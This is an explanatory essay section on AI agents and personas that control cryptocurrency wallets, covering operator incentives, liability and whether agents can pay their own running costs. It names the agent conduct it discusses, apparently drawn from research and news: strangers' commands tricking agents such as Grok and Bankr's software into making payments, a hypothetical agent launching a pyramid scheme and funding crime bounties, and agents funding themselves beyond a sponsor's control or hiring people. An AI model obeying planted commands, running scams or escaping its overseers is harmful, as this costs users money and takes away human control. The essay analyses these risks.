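The risks probably depend on how the operator is paid. An operator who earns trading fees profits from a sudden burst of attention, even hostile attention. Subscriptions depend more on whether people want to come back, and a platform like Twitch can suspend a channel for offensive remarks, as it did Neuro-sama's. A less obvious risk of steady income is that an operator could exploit fans' affection by having a character plead for money, much as Evil Neuro did, perhaps in jest, in January 2026.

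None of this shows that money made any of these personas more provocative. To find out, someone would have to compare which drafts an operator published and rejected before and after the fees began. An agent given delegated funds can have the same incentive to be provocative, for instance if a company gives it an advertising budget and tells it to win as many retweets as possible.

### Messages and gifts from strangers

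Anyone can send tokens to a public wallet, and a public chatbot reads messages from many people it has no reason to trust. The thefts from AIxbt and from Grok's wallet both relied on an attacker's commands, and the theft from Grok's wallet may also have relied on the gift of the membership token. Lobstar Wilde's accident shows that a gift can cause trouble even without an attack.

How much damage a message can do depends on what the agent has the power to do. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, distinguishes between agents that answer questions, agents that turn commands into transactions, and agents that pursue a goal over many steps. Truth Terminal comes closest to the first kind, Bankr's software to the second and Lobstar Wilde to the third. Strangers got Bankr's software and Lobstar Wilde to make payments, but could only get Truth Terminal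 to produce text.

Automatic checks may be open to manipulation. Romandini and colleagues describe how ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building AI agents, scores proposed transactions by risk, using a token's performance and market conditions, and blocks those that score badly. A promoter who can double the price of a thinly traded token with a few thousand dollars may also be able to improve the scores of transactions involving it.

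An agent with delegated funds faces the same basic problem whenever it reads a web page or an email from outside, and a famous agent faces more attempts to fool it. If each malicious message has a one in 10,000 chance of working, an obscure shopping agent that receives 100 of them has a 1% chance of being fooled, while a famous persona that receives 50,000 has a 99% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice they are not, which probably increases the danger, because attackers can read one another's public messages and copy whatever nearly worked.

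Allen and colleagues expect that training models to resist such messages will not be enough as agents gain access to more infrastructure, and they call for defences in the surrounding system. The theft from Grok's wallet supports their view, because Grok only reworded some text and Bankr's system made the payment. The known thefts were small, and spending limits would have prevented most of them. But a safeguard works only while it is switched on, and Bankr's first block on Grok was off when the theft happened.

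### Who pays for harm

When a persona causes a loss, the operator can say the AI acted on its own, the platform can say it does not control the wallet, and token holders can point out that they control nothing. Bankr, for example, disclaimed custody of Grok's wallet after the theft.

The public ledger does not settle such disputes because, as Yu and colleagues point out, it records what a wallet did but not whether a person or a program started the transaction. An insider who sold at the peak price could blame the agent, and buyers would need the operator's private logs to prove otherwise. A court can order the operator to produce them, but someone must first pay for a lawsuit, which is not worthwhile for a person who has lost four dollars.

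Buyers of ai16z's token got around this by suing as a group. The project launched in October 2024 as a venture fund run by an AI, and later took the name ElizaOS. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), a law firm filed a class action in April 2026 against founder Shaw Walters, his company and others, alleging that they had advertised an independent AI manager while Walters and other insiders controlled the project. In August Walters said the claim was ridiculous but he could not afford to fight it, and that the project had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds to settle.

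The settlement weakens the idea that victims of an AI persona have no one to sue. The claim that an AI was in charge was part of the alleged deception, so it exposed the operators to legal action instead of protecting them. Courts have also let people sue over what a chatbot wrote. In 2025, according to Qu and colleagues, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability case brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

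But the holders probably did not recover much. Yu and colleagues report that the project's treasury fell from a peak of $23 million to $138,957 on 30 November 2025. If it was still that size when the case settled, it held about $1.40 for each of the roughly 101,000 holders they counted, before lawyers' fees. The other available funds may have raised the total. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true, so the case sets no precedent.

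On this evidence, victims are more likely to find that the defendant can't pay than to have no one to sue. The exceptions are anonymous operators and perhaps the makers of sealed agents, who could argue that they had no power to prevent the harm. A person who delegates funds to an agent usually has a contract with the company that provides it, and anyone else the agent harms can start with a claim against that person.

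### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels argue that AI systems can do kinds of harm with cryptocurrency that they could not do with ordinary money. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent starts a pyramid scheme. It runs the scheme through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules.

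Nobody can alter or delete most smart contracts, so the scheme may keep taking money after the operator has switched the agent off. Investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent. The agent could also use the proceeds to fund a second contract that offers a bounty for a crime. That contract would pay automatically once someone met its conditions, so the criminal would not have to trust the agent or even know that it was an AI. Marino and Juels call these three dangers autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

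Marino and Juels acknowledge several gaps in their argument. Exchanges and some token issuers can intervene, and investigators can follow payments on the public ledger. Ethereum has also rolled back past transactions at least once. A critic might add that criminals already run pyramid schemes on blockchains without AI. Marino and Juels reply that agents can work on a larger scale than people, make errors of their own, and may seek money as a step towards goals that nobody intended.

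The cases support the point about irreversible payments, since Grok's wallet got money back only because the attacker returned it. The point about anonymity fits them badly, because a persona that depends on public attention has a well-known account, often a published wallet address and usually a named operator. An obscure agent with delegated funds could hide much more easily, so in this respect fame makes an AI system safer. As for automatic bounties, Lobstar Wilde paid strangers for tasks without needing a smart contract, because it judged their work itself.

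### Money without a sponsor

A sponsor who pays an AI system's bills can stop paying. Gifts and fees that have already reached a wallet carry no such condition. Qu and colleagues say that an agent can support itself once its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs over the same period:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference costs come from running the language model, tool costs from outside services the agent pays for, and cloud costs from rented computers and storage. Transaction costs are blockchain fees, and retry costs are the money wasted on failed attempts.

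Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour, which the AI company MiniMax reported for its M2.5 model under certain settings. At that rate, the roughly $300,000 in Lobstar Wilde's wallet on the evening of its mistaken gift would pay for about 34 years of continuous operation.

That figure is misleading because it treats tokens as cash. If the $300,000 were in AI tokens that fell by 93%, the average fall in Yu and colleagues' study, it would shrink to $21,000 and pay for less than two and a half years, even if the agent could sell everything at the market price. The typical AI token is also small. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives a median market value of $234,397, down from $5.2 million in an earlier count, partly because hundreds of small tokens joined the market between the two counts.

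Useful work may also cost far more than $1 an hour. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in November 2026, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in a set of benchmark tests, or about $35 an hour. At that rate, $300,000 would last 353 days and $21,000 would last less than a month.

An agent could also try to cover its costs by working. Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could do this reliably, partly because the best one had completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard that a client would accept. This benchmark, made by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of real freelance jobs in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The 2.5% figure dates from 2025 and is badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase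 in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each. Multiplying that average by the success rate gives a rough estimate of what an agent could expect to earn per attempt if clients paid only for acceptable work. The Center for AI Safety limited what each agent could spend on a project.

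| Model | Projects completed acceptably | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $241 | Not reported |

The estimate assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This is reasonable, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did not succeed less often on projects that take humans longer. Most agents stayed within the spending limits, so actual costs were often lower. If Fable 5.2 costs no more per project than Fable 5 was allowed to spend, it could make a profit. But a few large projects raise the average. Scale AI puts the median project at $200 and about 11.5 hours of human work, and Fable 5.2 could expect only $83 from a $200 project.

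A working freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and avoid a reputation for bad work. Fable 5.2 would still disappoint the client on more than half its projects, and an agent may not be able to tell which ones. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI system judge GPT-5.5's work, the system accepted 17.9% of the projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge would, at best, send out nearly two bad projects for every good one.

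Real jobs are often messier than benchmark projects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say that the index's tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But an agent does not need to be a good employee to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues point out that it could do so with a narrow kind of job, or by working only when work is profitable.

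There is much less direct evidence of what agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite a man who said on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, running an agent for a week costs $168, so this one might barely have covered its costs. Trading does not look like an easier way to earn money. ElizaOS's developers told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, although the models have improved since then.

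The AI personas that became rich got their money mainly from gifts, tokens and trading fees. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that agents seeking the highest return currently turn to token speculation rather than useful services. Attention can therefore cover an agent's running costs before the agent is competent enough to earn money from useful work. Even a faded token may bring in enough. At a 0.5% fee, LOBSTAR's trading in about June 2026 would still have brought in some $280 a day. That would cover an agent that costs $1 an hour, or $24 a day, but not one running at Fable 5.2's benchmark rate, which costs $849 a day.

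An agent with money still depends on the company that hosts it, which can shut down the agent's server or close its account regardless of the balance.

An AI agent can hire people more easily than it can escape its host. Lobstar Wilde paid strangers $500 each for small tasks, and $300,000 would cover 600 such payments. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where AI agents can hire people for physical work, and worry that an agent could recruit helpers for crimes such as drug dealing. Lobstar Wilde's tasks were harmless by comparison, and people could refuse them, but for one of the tasks a man went up a snowy mountain in Utah. If he had been hurt, the obvious person to sue would have been Pash, who had not chosen the task and may not have supplied the money.
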